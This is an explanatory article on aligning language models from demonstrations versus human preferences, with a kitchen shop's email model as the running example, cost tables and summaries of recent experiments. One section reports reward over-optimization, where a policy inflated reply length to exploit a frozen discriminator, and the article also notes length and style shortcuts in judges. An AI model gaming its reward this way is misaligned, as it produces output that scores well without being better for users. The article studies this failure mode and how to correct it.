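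A team can skip labelling by downloading a finished reward model, as Amazon's researchers did when they trained Rufus-Air with a Skywork model. The downloaded model reflects other people's preferences about other people's prompts. In 2023 two open reward models predicted Meta's helpfulness choices with 53% and 54% accuracy, barely better than chance, while Meta's own model scored 63%. Open reward models have improved a great deal since, but the shop should still test one on its own emails. With 500 comparisons by its own staff, it could measure an accuracy of around 80% to within about 3.5 points.

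Starting with public preference datasets is cheaper than collecting every comparison yourself. Meta trained its first reward models on them while it was still collecting its own comparisons, and kept them in the mixture after seeing no harm from them. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data, so anyone who wants to repeat this kind of training with human labels still has to buy them.

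### A budget for the kitchen shop

Suppose the shop wants to train an open model with 8 billion parameters to answer its emails. It plans four rounds of reinforcement learning, whichever way it learns the reward. Each round, including training the reward model or discriminator, takes 210 GPU-hours at $3 per GPU-hour. The demonstration routes begin with SFT, which takes another 20 GPU-hours. Engineering takes eight weeks at $4,000 a week. These figures are all assumptions, chosen to be plausible and easy to change.

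For the preference route, the shop buys 10,000 comparisons, the low end of NextWealth's range for a production system. It pays $1.50 each because the annotators must learn its returns policy. For the demonstration route, it takes 10,000 replies from the archive and pays someone $25 an hour to remove personal details and bad replies, at 36 seconds per reply. Two more columns show 10,000 comparisons by an AI judge at 6 cents each and 10,000 replies written to order at $5 each. Every route needs 500 human comparisons to test the result.

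| | Comparisons by people | Comparisons by an AI judge | Replies from the archive | Replies written to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | $15,000 | $600 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Test labels | $750 | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Compute | $2,520 | $2,520 | $2,580 | $2,580 |
| Engineering | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| **Total** | **$50,270** | **$35,870** | **$37,830** | **$85,330** |

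Compute is a small part of the cost for every kind of data. It was also small for InstructGPT, where SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second) and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Switching to DPO would remove most of the compute from the preference columns, but it would save more in engineer's time.

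Using the archive instead of human comparisons saves the shop about $12,400, enough to pay for roughly three weeks of engineering. If the discriminator is as hard to stabilise as some researchers found, a month of extra work would cancel the saving. Label costs matter more on a larger project. The first column's labels would cost $150,000 for 100,000 comparisons, or $80,000 for 10,000 comparisons at the $8 expert rate.

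Writing replies to order is expensive in the table partly because the table assumes 10,000 of them. That is a lot for one task, since InstructGPT used about 13,000 demonstrations across all kinds of requests. The shop could buy 3,000 written replies for the price of its 10,000 comparisons. The cheapest option is plain SFT on the archive. If that takes three weeks of engineering, it costs about $15,300. Learning a reward from the same replies would cost $22,500 more, so it has to add at least that much value.

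The costs also change after launch. Each further round of 2,500 comparisons costs $3,750. The archive grows for free only while agents keep answering emails. Once the model answers most of them, new human replies will come mainly from the difficult cases it hands over. The shop could instead have agents edit a sample of the model's drafts before sending them. Each edit would produce both a demonstration and a comparison.

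## Which does better when the two are compared directly?

The kitchen shop's archive saves money only if a reward learned from it is about as good as one learned from paid comparisons. Language models wrote the demonstrations in every experiment below, so none of the experiments tests an archive like the shop's.

### GPT-4's answers against human choices

The most direct test is in Sun and van der Schaar's 2024 paper. It uses HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of replies, with one part about helpfulness and the other about harmlessness. The researchers had GPT-4 write new answers to the same prompts, which gave them 42,700 demonstrations for helpfulness and 25,600 for harmlessness, where a content filter blocked many requests. They used the helpfulness demonstrations for SFT on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and the harmlessness demonstrations for SFT on GPT-2, OpenAI's model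 from 2019.

They then trained one reward model from the demonstrations and another from the human choices. Each picked the best of N replies from the SFT model, and GPT-4 compared the two picks.

| GPT-4's verdict | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-based pick is better | 42% | 32% |
| Tie | 35% | 30% |
| Preference-based pick is better | 23% | 38% |

Given the paper's margins of error, the harmlessness gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the helpfulness gap is a little over two standard errors. On helpfulness, replies picked using either reward beat an ordinary reply from the SFT model at least 93% of the time. On harmlessness, the demonstration-based pick beat the ordinary reply 68% of the time and lost 18%, while the preference-based pick won 49% and lost 25%.

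GPT-4 was a biased judge because it was assessing how well the two rewards had picked out replies in its own style. The bias is limited, since both rewards chose from the same SFT model's replies, all of which imitate GPT-4 to some degree. The researchers also used public reward models as judges, and the demonstration-based reward again matched or beat the preference-based one.

A bigger problem is that the preference-based reward was given a harder task. It was trained on choices between replies that other models had written, then used to score the SFT model's replies. The demonstration-based reward's training data included the SFT model's own replies. A developer using RLHF would normally collect new comparisons of those replies, as Meta did every week for Llama 2, but this experiment included none.

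The two datasets also differ in text quality. SFT on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF hardly improved the models. DPO did better when GPT-4's answers were preferred and the untrained model's were rejected than it did with the human choices. The experiment therefore partly compares GPT-4 with the older chatbots that wrote the HH-RLHF replies. A shop whose agents write worse than GPT-4 shouldn't expect the same result.

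### A classifier can learn who wrote the reply

The demonstration-based reward in this experiment wasn't learned directly from GPT-4's answers. A discriminator trained to separate GPT-4's answers from the untrained model's could rely on GPT-4's choice of verbs, formatting and other habits, just as it could rely on the sign-off in the shop's replies.

Comparing GPT-4's answers with the SFT model's is even riskier, because SFT has already closed part of the gap in quality, so the models' different habits make up more of the remaining difference. Preference data mostly avoids this problem, since the same model usually writes both replies.

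To fix this, Sun and van der Schaar take both sets of replies from the same model, using those from after SFT as positive examples and those from before SFT as negative ones. With public reward models as judges, this version picked better replies than either discriminator trained on GPT-4's own answers.

The remedy can't remove the problem completely, because SFT copies habits too. If the shop fine-tuned a model on its archive, the model would start signing off "Warmest wishes, Dana", and the classifier could use that. With unlimited data, the best classifier's score is

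$$
r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y\mid x)}
$$

where π_init is the model before SFT. The reward therefore favours whatever SFT made more likely. This is a good guide to quality if SFT mostly taught the model good things, and a bad one if it mostly taught the model to sound like Dana. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities could compute this ratio without training a classifier. A trained classifier would have to do better than the ratio to be worth the trouble, perhaps by ignoring details of wording.

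A more recent experiment gives some idea of how much authorship can matter. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a discriminator to separate answers by GPT-5.1 from answers by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. The discriminator's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen demonstration higher than a randomly chosen reply from the other set, was 0.875, compared with 0.5 for chance.

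When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions used for the demonstrations and the other with neutral instructions, the AUC fell to 0.676. Much of the first discriminator's success therefore came from differences between the two models. Some of those differences are in quality, so the drop doesn't measure authorship alone.

The score also wasn't very useful for choosing replies, despite its high AUC. The team drew 16 replies from GPT-OSS-20B and compared the highest-scoring one with another picked at random. The highest-scoring reply won 58.2% of the decided comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 replies were too similar for selection to help much. One would also expect a small gain from a classifier that relies partly on authorship, since the same model wrote all 16 replies.

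### Learning a reward from eight numbers

Wiliński and colleagues' method, Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), limits what the discriminator can learn by giving it eight numbers about each reply instead of the text. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from Gemma 3-27B, a larger Google model. Five measure how much of the reply belongs to each of five topics, which a statistical program finds automatically, and the last is the reply's length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, so anyone can see what it rewards.

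PARED uses demonstrations to weight Gemma's judgements of quality, so it depends on demonstrations less than it first appears to.

The main experiment used 2,000 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-5.1 answered each one twice, once for adults and once for children, giving 4,000 demonstrations. The team trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B. For PARED, the training used GRPO with a KL penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model it started from. It judged every pair in both orders, and the team counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed.

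| Training | Wins, Qwen2.5-3B | Wins, Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then direct reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| DPO without SFT | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| Direct reward without SFT | 72.4% | 68.4% |

The percentages leave out ties. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the plain average of Gemma's two quality scores, with no discriminator.

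For Qwen, PARED scored 3.8 points higher than DPO after SFT, but their 95% intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2% for PARED, 78.9 to 84.7% for DPO). If we treat the two results as independent, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors. Nobody compared the two models' answers directly, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

With Gemma, PARED beat DPO by 7.6 points but lost to the direct reward by 14, so ignoring the demonstrations' information about the weights gave the best result. With Qwen, PARED beat the direct reward, which made the SFT model worse. Results from two models aren't enough to explain the difference.

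PARED did better than SFT alone in a second setting, where DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 4,000 prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback. Qwen's win rate was 56.1% after SFT, 66.6% after SFT and PARED, and 71.7% after PARED alone. With only 500 of the HH-RLHF demonstrations, SFT reached 57.9% and adding PARED raised it to 65.5%. The team reports no DPO result in either case.

### DPO without human preferences

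The DPO models in the table were trained with GPT-5.1's demonstrations as the "preferred" replies and stored replies from Qwen as the "rejected" ones. None of the human choices in HH-RLHF were used, so the experiment compares two ways of using demonstrations and can't show whether demonstrations are better than human preferences.

The appendix to Wiliński and colleagues' paper explains how close the two methods are. Suppose we see two replies, a and b, and know that one is a demonstration and the other comes from a model ν. The probability that a is the demonstration is

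$$
\frac{\pi_E(a\mid x)\,\nu(b\mid x)}{\pi_E(a\mid x)\,\nu(b\mid x)+\pi_E(b\mid x)\,\nu(a\mid x)}
=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid x)}{\nu(a\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_E(b\mid x)}{\nu(b\mid x)}\right)
$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(π_E/ν) as the reward, and a discriminator estimates the same log-ratio. That ratio describes how the demonstrator's replies differ from the model's, but no judge has said which reply is better.

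The methods differ in what they can learn about this ratio. DPO trains on the full text, so it can pick up anything that sets the demonstrations apart, including a helpful refund date and a useless sign-off. PARED can't learn to reward the refund date unless one of its eight numbers reflects it. This limit keeps it from learning many irrelevant differences, but someone has to know in advance which properties matter.

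Their training also differed. DPO took 250 steps on stored pairs, while PARED took 1,250 steps on new responses from the policy. The use of new responses alone may explain a lead of this size. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of the field, cites a 2024 comparison on HH-RLHF in which PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties.

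DPO had a further disadvantage with Gemma because the rejected replies still came from Qwen. Gemma was therefore trained to avoid another model's text instead of its own mistakes.

### Longer replies for a higher reward

PARED's readable weights were useful when one version of the method failed. That version fitted the discriminator once and kept it frozen while training the Qwen model that had already been through SFT. Over the run, the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

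The cause was the discriminator, which scored longer replies as more likely to be demonstrations. It used length as a feature, measured as the token count divided by 2,048. For adults, the weight on length was 2.57 and the weight on its square was 2.75. Increasing a reply's length from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore multiplied its odds of being scored as a demonstration by more than ten, if we ignore the terms that multiply length by other features. For children, the weight on length was 3.75 and the weight on its square was 0.88.

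By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, meaning that a reply from the policy outscored a real demonstration about 92% of the time, although it was nearly three times as long. This is reward over-optimization, and it undid most of the improvement from SFT. The model's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, compared with 79.0% after SFT alone.

The frozen discriminator was not trained on the policy's overlong replies, so its weights were never corrected. The main version of PARED refits the discriminator throughout training on the original data and recent policy replies, labeled as the policy's. Once those replies become too long, length stops being a sign of a demonstration. With refitting, the average reply grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, the AUC stayed near 0.54 and the win rate was 85.8%. In a direct comparison, the refitted version beat the frozen one 84.2% of the time.

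Removing length from the features also worked. Without it, the SFT model reached 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one, so refitting made almost no difference. But a developer has to spot the shortcut before removing it, and may also want replies of a certain length. Refitting can correct a shortcut that nobody expected, if one of the features reveals it.

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shortcut. According to Wiliński and colleagues, its method, VARL, combines demonstrations with a program that checks answers. The discriminator's score counts only when an answer passes the check, so the program enforces correctness and the demonstrations shape how the model reaches the answer. Discriminators that read whole stories exploited length and made training unstable, but those that used summarised features were steadier.

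One result for the refitted version is hard to reconcile with the theory that training on a discriminator's score brings the policy closer to the demonstrations. Without SFT, training Qwen this way reduced a measure of distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations by about 69%, as expected. After SFT, the discriminator could barely distinguish the policy from the demonstrations (its AUC was 0.52), and further training tripled the distance, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The win rate in that run still rose from 79.0% to 85.8%.

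Closer imitation of these features can't explain that gain. But replies got about 17% longer, and Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the judge's preference for certain styles or lengths.

### Training on both kinds of data

A developer with both demonstrations and preferences can use both, usually by running SFT on the demonstrations and training a reward model on the preferences. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes information because the reward model never learns from the demonstrations. They cite earlier work on Atari games in which using both kinds of data usually gave much better results than using either alone.

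The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues explains why one reward can fit both. A demonstration is a choice from all possible replies, while a preference label is a choice between two. If the reference policy gives every reply the same probability, restricting the choice to two replies turns the maximum-entropy formula for demonstrations into the Bradley-Terry formula. A joint method can therefore look for the reward that makes both sets of choices as probable as possible:

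$$
\max_r\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{*})}\big[\log\pi_r(y^{*}\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^{+},y^{-})}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)\big]
$$

Here π_r is the best policy under the reward r and the usual KL penalty, and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. With w at zero, this is ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues call the method Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It alternates between two steps:

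1. PPO improves the policy under the current reward.
2. The reward model raises the scores of demonstrations, lowers those of the policy's own replies, and widens the gap between preferred and rejected replies.

To see how this differs from the usual method, suppose the shop can reply only with a refund or a voucher, and its archive contains 60 refunds and 40 vouchers. Judges have compared the two replies ten times and preferred the refund nine times.

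With β at 1, RLHF multiplies the SFT model's odds of 60 to 40 by the judges' odds of 9 to 1, so the final policy sends a refund 93% of the time. With equal weight on each record, AIHF pools the counts. The refund has 69 of the 110 records, so its policy sends a refund 63% of the time.

If three labels changed, so that the judges preferred the refund in only six of the ten comparisons, RLHF's figure would drop 24 points to 69%, and AIHF's would drop less than three points to 60%. Li and colleagues give AIHF's stability as a reason to prefer the joint method when one kind of data is scarce.

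But pooling assumes that agents and judges want the same thing. If agents sent vouchers because no manager was around to approve refunds, 100 such replies would outweigh ten comparisons that favor refunds. Giving the comparisons more weight would help, if the shop knew it had this problem.

For their smaller experiments, Li and colleagues used Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They treated 10,000 preferred replies from HH-RLHF as demonstrations and used the other pairs as preferences. With either 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, AIHF eventually scored higher than RLHF on a single public reward model, using the same data, and stayed closer to the SFT model. However, people had already chosen the demonstrations over alternatives, so they contained preference information too.

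The larger experiments started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B. They used 208,000 dialogues from UltraChat as demonstrations and 61,100 pairs from UltraFeedback, labeled by GPT-4, as preferences. AIHF did better than the other methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues also report how often each learned reward picked the better reply on RewardBench. The average over its four categories was 51.2% for DPO's implicit reward, 71.2% for an ordinary preference-based reward model and 72.6% for AIHF's.

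AIHF's small lead comes from the reasoning category, where its accuracy was 76.8%, against 69.2% for the preference-based model. In the other three categories, the two models were within about a point of each other. AIHF's reward model also had the additional UltraChat data, so the gain shows that the demonstrations helped, but not that AIHF makes better use of the same data.

These figures allow a rough comparison with the demonstration-only reward from *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, which started from the same Mistral model and also used UltraChat. That reward scored about 70% overall, close to the preference-based model's 71.2%, but its strengths were different:

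| RewardBench category | Reward from demonstrations | Reward from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 88% | 69% |
| Safety | 49% | 64% |

The two rewards were learned from different prompts and different amounts of data, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the earlier guess that dialogues like UltraChat's contain too few refusals. Preference data can include a harmful answer marked as worse than a safer one. But the result conflicts with Sun and van der Schaar's, in which demonstrations did better on harmlessness, probably because they included thousands of GPT-4's answers to harmful prompts. Which examples a team collects may matter more than whether it records them as demonstrations or preferences.

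### Small students and strong teachers

Language models did most of the work in these experiments.

| Experiment | Models trained | Source of demonstrations | Source of preferences | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and van der Schaar | GPT-2, Gemma 2B | GPT-4 | people | GPT-4, public reward models |
| Wiliński and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma 3-4B | GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | none | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
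| Li and colleagues, smaller models | Pythia, up to 2.8B | chatbot replies that people preferred | people | public reward model |
| Li and colleagues, larger models | Mistral 7B | OpenAI models | GPT-4 | standard tests |

In the first two experiments, a small model learned from a much stronger one, so it had a lot to gain from imitation, whatever the method. A laboratory training the strongest model available has no better model to copy. Preferences may have a larger advantage there, since people can judge answers that are better than those they could write. None of these experiments used a model large enough to test that.

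Model-written demonstrations are also more consistent than archived replies. GPT-5.1 answered every prompt for a given audience under the same instructions. The shop's replies come from several agents, some of them new or in a hurry, and a model trained to imitate them learns their mistakes too. The published results therefore probably overstate how well demonstrations from an ordinary workplace would work. However, the shop's agents know its returns policy, and a general-purpose model does not.

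Using a model as judge creates a different bias. Wiliński and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which corrects for a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but not for a bias towards long, neatly formatted answers. A small model trained on GPT-5.1's replies is likely to produce more of those, so it may win only because it has learned to write like a large language model.

The shop could run a fairer test on its own emails. It would start from one SFT model and learn two rewards, one from the archive and one from its staff's choices between that model's replies. It would then train one policy on each reward, using the same algorithm and number of steps. Staff would compare the two policies' replies without knowing which policy produced each one. If one policy's replies are better 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons, not counting ties, would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting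 the difference. At $1.50 each, they would cost about $1,200.

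## What can be done when the model is reachable only through an API?

A business that uses a language model only through an API can still train smaller models of its own, choose among the language model's replies, and change the text it sends to the model. It can't use the training methods described so far, because it has no access to the model's parameters.

### What each method needs

SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO use different losses, but all update the policy's parameters using gradients. Best-of-N and prompting don't change the parameters. IRL is partly possible without access to the parameters, because it learns a reward first and usually trains a policy on it afterwards.

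| What the customer can reach | SFT | DPO | PPO or GRPO | IRL | Best-of-N | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | no | no | no | reward only | yes | yes |
| Text and log-probabilities | no | no | no | reward only | yes | yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | if offered | if offered | if offered | reward, and policy if offered | yes | yes |
| All parameters | yes | yes | yes | reward and policy | yes | yes |

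An API that returns log-probabilities still isn't enough for DPO, which uses them in its loss but also needs gradients. Some other methods steer the text as the model writes it, using the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, mention two of these, GenARM and DeAL, which don't work when the API returns only text.

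Some providers offer hosted fine-tuning. The customer uploads data, and the provider, which has the model's parameters, trains a private version and serves it through the same API.

API-only access therefore doesn't always rule out training. Providers offer different training methods for different models, and these offerings change, so the kitchen shop has to check the current documentation for the model it rents. For reinforcement learning, it also has to check which graders (programs or models that score responses) the service accepts. If the service accepts only answer-checking programs, for example, the shop can't use it to train against a discriminator learned from its archive.

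### Choosing among rented replies

A reward model can score any model's replies, so the shop could train one with 8 billion parameters on its own hardware, using its staff's choices between pairs of the rented model's replies. It could also have the rented model answer 10,000 old emails and train a discriminator to tell those replies from the ones its agents wrote. The shop could then sample 16 replies to each new email and use either the reward model or the discriminator to pick the highest-scoring one.

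Suppose the provider charges $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. An email with brief instructions takes 300 tokens and a reply takes 500, so each reply costs 0.46 cents. The 10,000 replies for the discriminator cost $46. Best-of-16 costs 7.36 cents per email, or $736 for 10,000 emails, compared with $46 for single replies.

Best-of-N can only pick from the replies the model writes. If one reply in five is good, 16 samples include at least one good reply 97% of the time. If only one in a hundred is good, that falls to 15%. A model that doesn't know the shop's returns policy may write good replies that rarely, and stating the policy in the prompt would help far more than extra samples.

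### Turning one tool into another

*On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes rewards, training and prompts as three interchangeable ways of adapting a model. Only two of the six possible conversions between them change the parameters of the model the customer wants to adapt.

| From | To | How | Changes that model's parameters? |
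|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Parameter update | reinforcement learning | yes |
| Prompt | Parameter update | train the model to respond without the prompt as it does with it | yes |
| Parameter update | Reward model | compare a model's probabilities before and after training | no |
| Parameter update | Prompt | look for a prompt that reproduces the trained model's behaviour | no |
| Reward model | Prompt | look for the prompt whose responses score highest | no |
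| Prompt | Reward model | instruct a language model to grade responses | no |

The third row is especially useful to a customer who has only API access. The shop could fine-tune a small open model on its archive, then rank the rented model's replies by how much the fine-tuning raised the small model's probability of producing each one. This is the log-ratio reward described earlier, so it also rewards irrelevant habits such as Dana's sign-off.

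Interchangeable methods aren't necessarily equally good. Cai, Li and colleagues note that prompts use up space in the model's input, that models can have difficulty finding and combining information in long prompts, and that a small change in wording can reverse the result. A reward model, by contrast, can identify a good response without giving the policy any way to produce one.

### Demonstrations in the prompt

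The simplest way to use demonstrations through an API is to put a few of them in the prompt. The InstructGPT experiments give a rough idea of how much this helped in 2022. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 was 85%, and it fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a good prompt with worked examples. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this reduced the reward gap from 1.73 to 0.90, or by almost half.

GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, so examples could improve its responses a lot. Most models available through an API today have already been trained with SFT and RLHF, so examples from the shop's archive would mainly add information about its policies and tone.

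Including five old emails with their replies, at 400 tokens per pair, adds 2,000 tokens to every request, which costs $40 for 10,000 emails. Including the whole archive of 10,000 pairs would add 4 million tokens and cost $8 per email, even if it fit in the model's context window. A practical system would search the archive for the few past emails most like the new one and include only those.

### In-context reinforcement learning, round by round

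Demonstrations show the model good replies, but give it no information about its own mistakes. In-context reinforcement learning supplies that by putting the model's earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt. The parameters stay fixed. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, use a deliberately bare version:

1. The program sends the model a description of the task, and the model responds.
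2. A scorer gives the response a number. The program stores both, with the word "Reward" before the number.
3. The program sends all the stored attempts, the task description and an instruction. In even rounds the instruction asks for a response completely different from every earlier one, and in odd rounds for one that will earn a higher reward.
4. The model responds again, and steps 2 and 3 repeat, with as many past attempts as the model's input allows.

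In a second version, the instruction lets the model choose between trying something new and improving on what worked. Neither version gives the model written criticism, unlike Self-Refine, where the model criticises and revises its own response, and Reflexion, where it writes a reflection on each attempt and keeps it for the next one.

The first test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played the game and also scored each step from 0 (24 can no longer be made) to 3 (24 can certainly be made).

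In the paper's illustration, the model must make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. One attempt starts with 10 − 4 = 6 and earns 3 points, because 6, 9 and 13 can still make 24. Its next step, 13 − 6 = 7, earns nothing. Another attempt earns 3 points each for 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, but ends with 6 + 4 = 10. With this record in the prompt, the model only has to change the last sign to get 6 × 4 = 24, whereas an independent sample would have to find the whole sequence again.

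### Do the gains exceed those of repeated sampling?

Any method that makes 50 attempts should beat one that makes a single attempt, so best-of-N is the most important comparison. Song and colleagues report it for four tasks, three of which have a plain numerical score:

| Task | Model | Best-of-N | Best method using written criticism | In-context reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, puzzles solved | GPT-4.1 | 49% | 47% | 90% |
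| ScienceWorld, points out of 100 | GPT-4.1 mini | 75 | 83 | 88 |
| Unseen abstracts, share of the text recovered | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The Game of 24 result covers 100 puzzles and 50 rounds. A puzzle counts as solved if any attempt so far was correct, so best-of-N is scored as if it had a perfect judge. The large gap therefore can't come from better selection. But without an exact checker, a user wouldn't know which of the 50 answers was right.

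ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 simulated science experiments, such as boiling water. The game awards points for completing parts of an experiment, so the scores don't depend on a language model's ratings.

The fourth task was to write a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence. GPT-4.1 rated each draft's coherence from 1 to 10. A language model then compared the final draft from in-context reinforcement learning with the highest-rated of 50 independent drafts. After a correction for length, it preferred the draft from in-context reinforcement learning 94% of the time. The rate was only 59% when the other draft came from Reflexion. Many of the independent drafts may have shared the top rating, which would make the choice among them close to random. People might also disagree with the language model's preferences.

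In the abstract-writing task, the model had only the title of a paper published after its training data ended. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's text appeared in the model's version. After 200 rounds, in-context reinforcement learning had recovered more of that text than the best of 1,024 independent attempts. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned from the reward, because it couldn't have memorised the abstracts.

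I would be more cautious about this result.

The measure counts recovered words and doesn't penalize extra ones, so a longer abstract can score higher without being more accurate. The reward also came from the hidden text, and a shop has no hidden ideal reply to compare its drafts with.

Other experiments in the paper test whether the rewards matter. Performance fell when the program replaced every reward with zero. It was also clearly lower when the prompt asked only for new and different responses, without showing rewards, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains. The researchers also assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to old responses at random and measured how Qwen3-32B, an open model, processed them. Of 2,048 attention heads (components that control which earlier text affects the next token), 597 responded to the rewards, compared with about 102 expected by chance.

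*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison with repeated sampling. Its method, LEAF, adds the latest answer, a verdict on it and any error messages to the prompt, and clears this memory every five attempts. The paper tests LEAF on mathematics, programming and science questions with two open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each method had 24 checked answers per problem.

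| Model | Solved by independent sampling | Solved by LEAF | Computation, compared with independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.4% | 80.8% | 1.7 times |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 78.2% | 84.5% | 1.9 times |

The gains were smaller than in the Game of 24, but LEAF matched the final result of independent sampling with only about a quarter as many checked answers. It was therefore more efficient even after counting the extra computation per answer.

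Independent samples often repeat the same mistakes. On one set of programming problems, more than three quarters of the failed samples produced the same failing test output as an earlier sample. When the prompt contained the previous answer, the models repeated a wrong answer 63% of the time without feedback on it and 36% of the time with feedback.

Reasoning models may gain less from sampling several responses, because they can try several approaches within one response. In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of puzzles in a single short attempt, but 47% when prompted to keep retrying before answering, almost as many as it solved with 50 short attempts per puzzle.

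On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B averaged 67% without help. It reached 80% with in-context reinforcement learning and 83% with Self-Refine. In the mathematics tests, the scorer had access to the correct answers, and Song and colleagues report no best-of-N result.

### The cost of resending the history

The model doesn't remember earlier calls, so each round has to send the previous attempts again. If every response has L tokens and there are K rounds, the resent history adds up to

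$$
L\,(0+1+\dots+(K-1))=\frac{L\,K(K-1)}{2}
$$

Over 20 rounds of 500-token responses, resending the earlier responses takes 500 × 190, or 95,000 tokens, while the new responses total only 10,000. Forty rounds would resend 390,000 tokens, about four times as many, and the 50 rounds used for the Game of 24 would resend 612,500 if the responses were this long.

At the prices assumed above, 20 independent replies to an email cost 9.2 cents. Twenty rounds with history cost 28.2 cents, enough for 61 independent replies. For this shop, the fair comparison is therefore between 20 rounds with history and best-of-61.

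Some providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed. The procedure suits such discounts because it puts the old attempts first and adds new ones after them. If the discount were 90%, the 20 rounds would cost 12.8 cents, the same as 28 independent replies. Song and colleagues compared methods by dollars spent on ScienceWorld, and in-context reinforcement learning still performed better than the other methods at larger budgets.

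Time is harder to save, because each round of interactive prompting has to wait for the one before, while the program can request 20 independent replies at once. If a reply takes ten seconds, 20 independent replies take about ten seconds in total, and 20 rounds take more than three minutes. That longer wait may be acceptable for email, but not for live chat.

### How much history helps?

The evidence on longer histories is mixed. Song and colleagues found that keeping only the last three attempts hurt performance. With Qwen3-32B, raising the input limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the share of AIME problems solved from 40% to 47%. But Chen, Xu and colleagues found no benefit from keeping three rounds instead of one, with 82.7% of problems solved either way.

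In-context reinforcement learning needs a longer history than LEAF because the model has to find a pattern across many scored attempts. With LEAF, the model corrects its latest answer, which already includes most of what was useful in earlier ones.

A long record can also keep the model on a poor approach. *Failing to Explore* (2026) suggests that this leads models to settle for low-quality solutions in interactive tasks. The paper's method regularly replaces the transcript with a summary of what the model has tried, what worked best and what remains to explore. This raised the rewards even though the summary adds no new information, and it leaves fewer tokens to resend.

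LEAF clears its memory for a similar reason. Without this clearing, answers were more accurate on average, but the models solved fewer problems overall. Staying with one approach seems to help on problems where it works but waste attempts on the others.

### Searching for a prompt to reuse

Those rounds improve only the reply to one customer. Prompt optimization uses API calls to find better instructions, which the shop can reuse for every email.

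Preference data can help even when users cannot train the model themselves. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with about 14,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They had ChatGPT compare the two responses and rewrite each prompt to ask for what had made the preferred one better. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the original and rewritten prompts. This small model rewrites a user's prompt before it goes to the large model.

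With GPT-3.5, responses to the rewritten prompts won 54% of comparisons and lost 32%, as judged by GPT-4. With GPT-4, they won 43% and lost 33%. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the prompts without learning from preferences, wins exceeded losses by only 4.6 points, compared with 22 for the full method. The preference data therefore accounted for most of the gain.

Cheng and colleagues also compared prompt rewriting with training on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model. Rewriting beat PPO by 14 and 8 points, and differed from DPO by only 0.2 and 0.9 points. Combining DPO with rewriting worked better than either alone. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may handle vague requests well without rewriting.

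When asked to improve a request for a summary, the rewriter tended to change the passage to be summarized as well as the instructions. To keep it from altering a customer's email, the shop would have to give it only the instructions.

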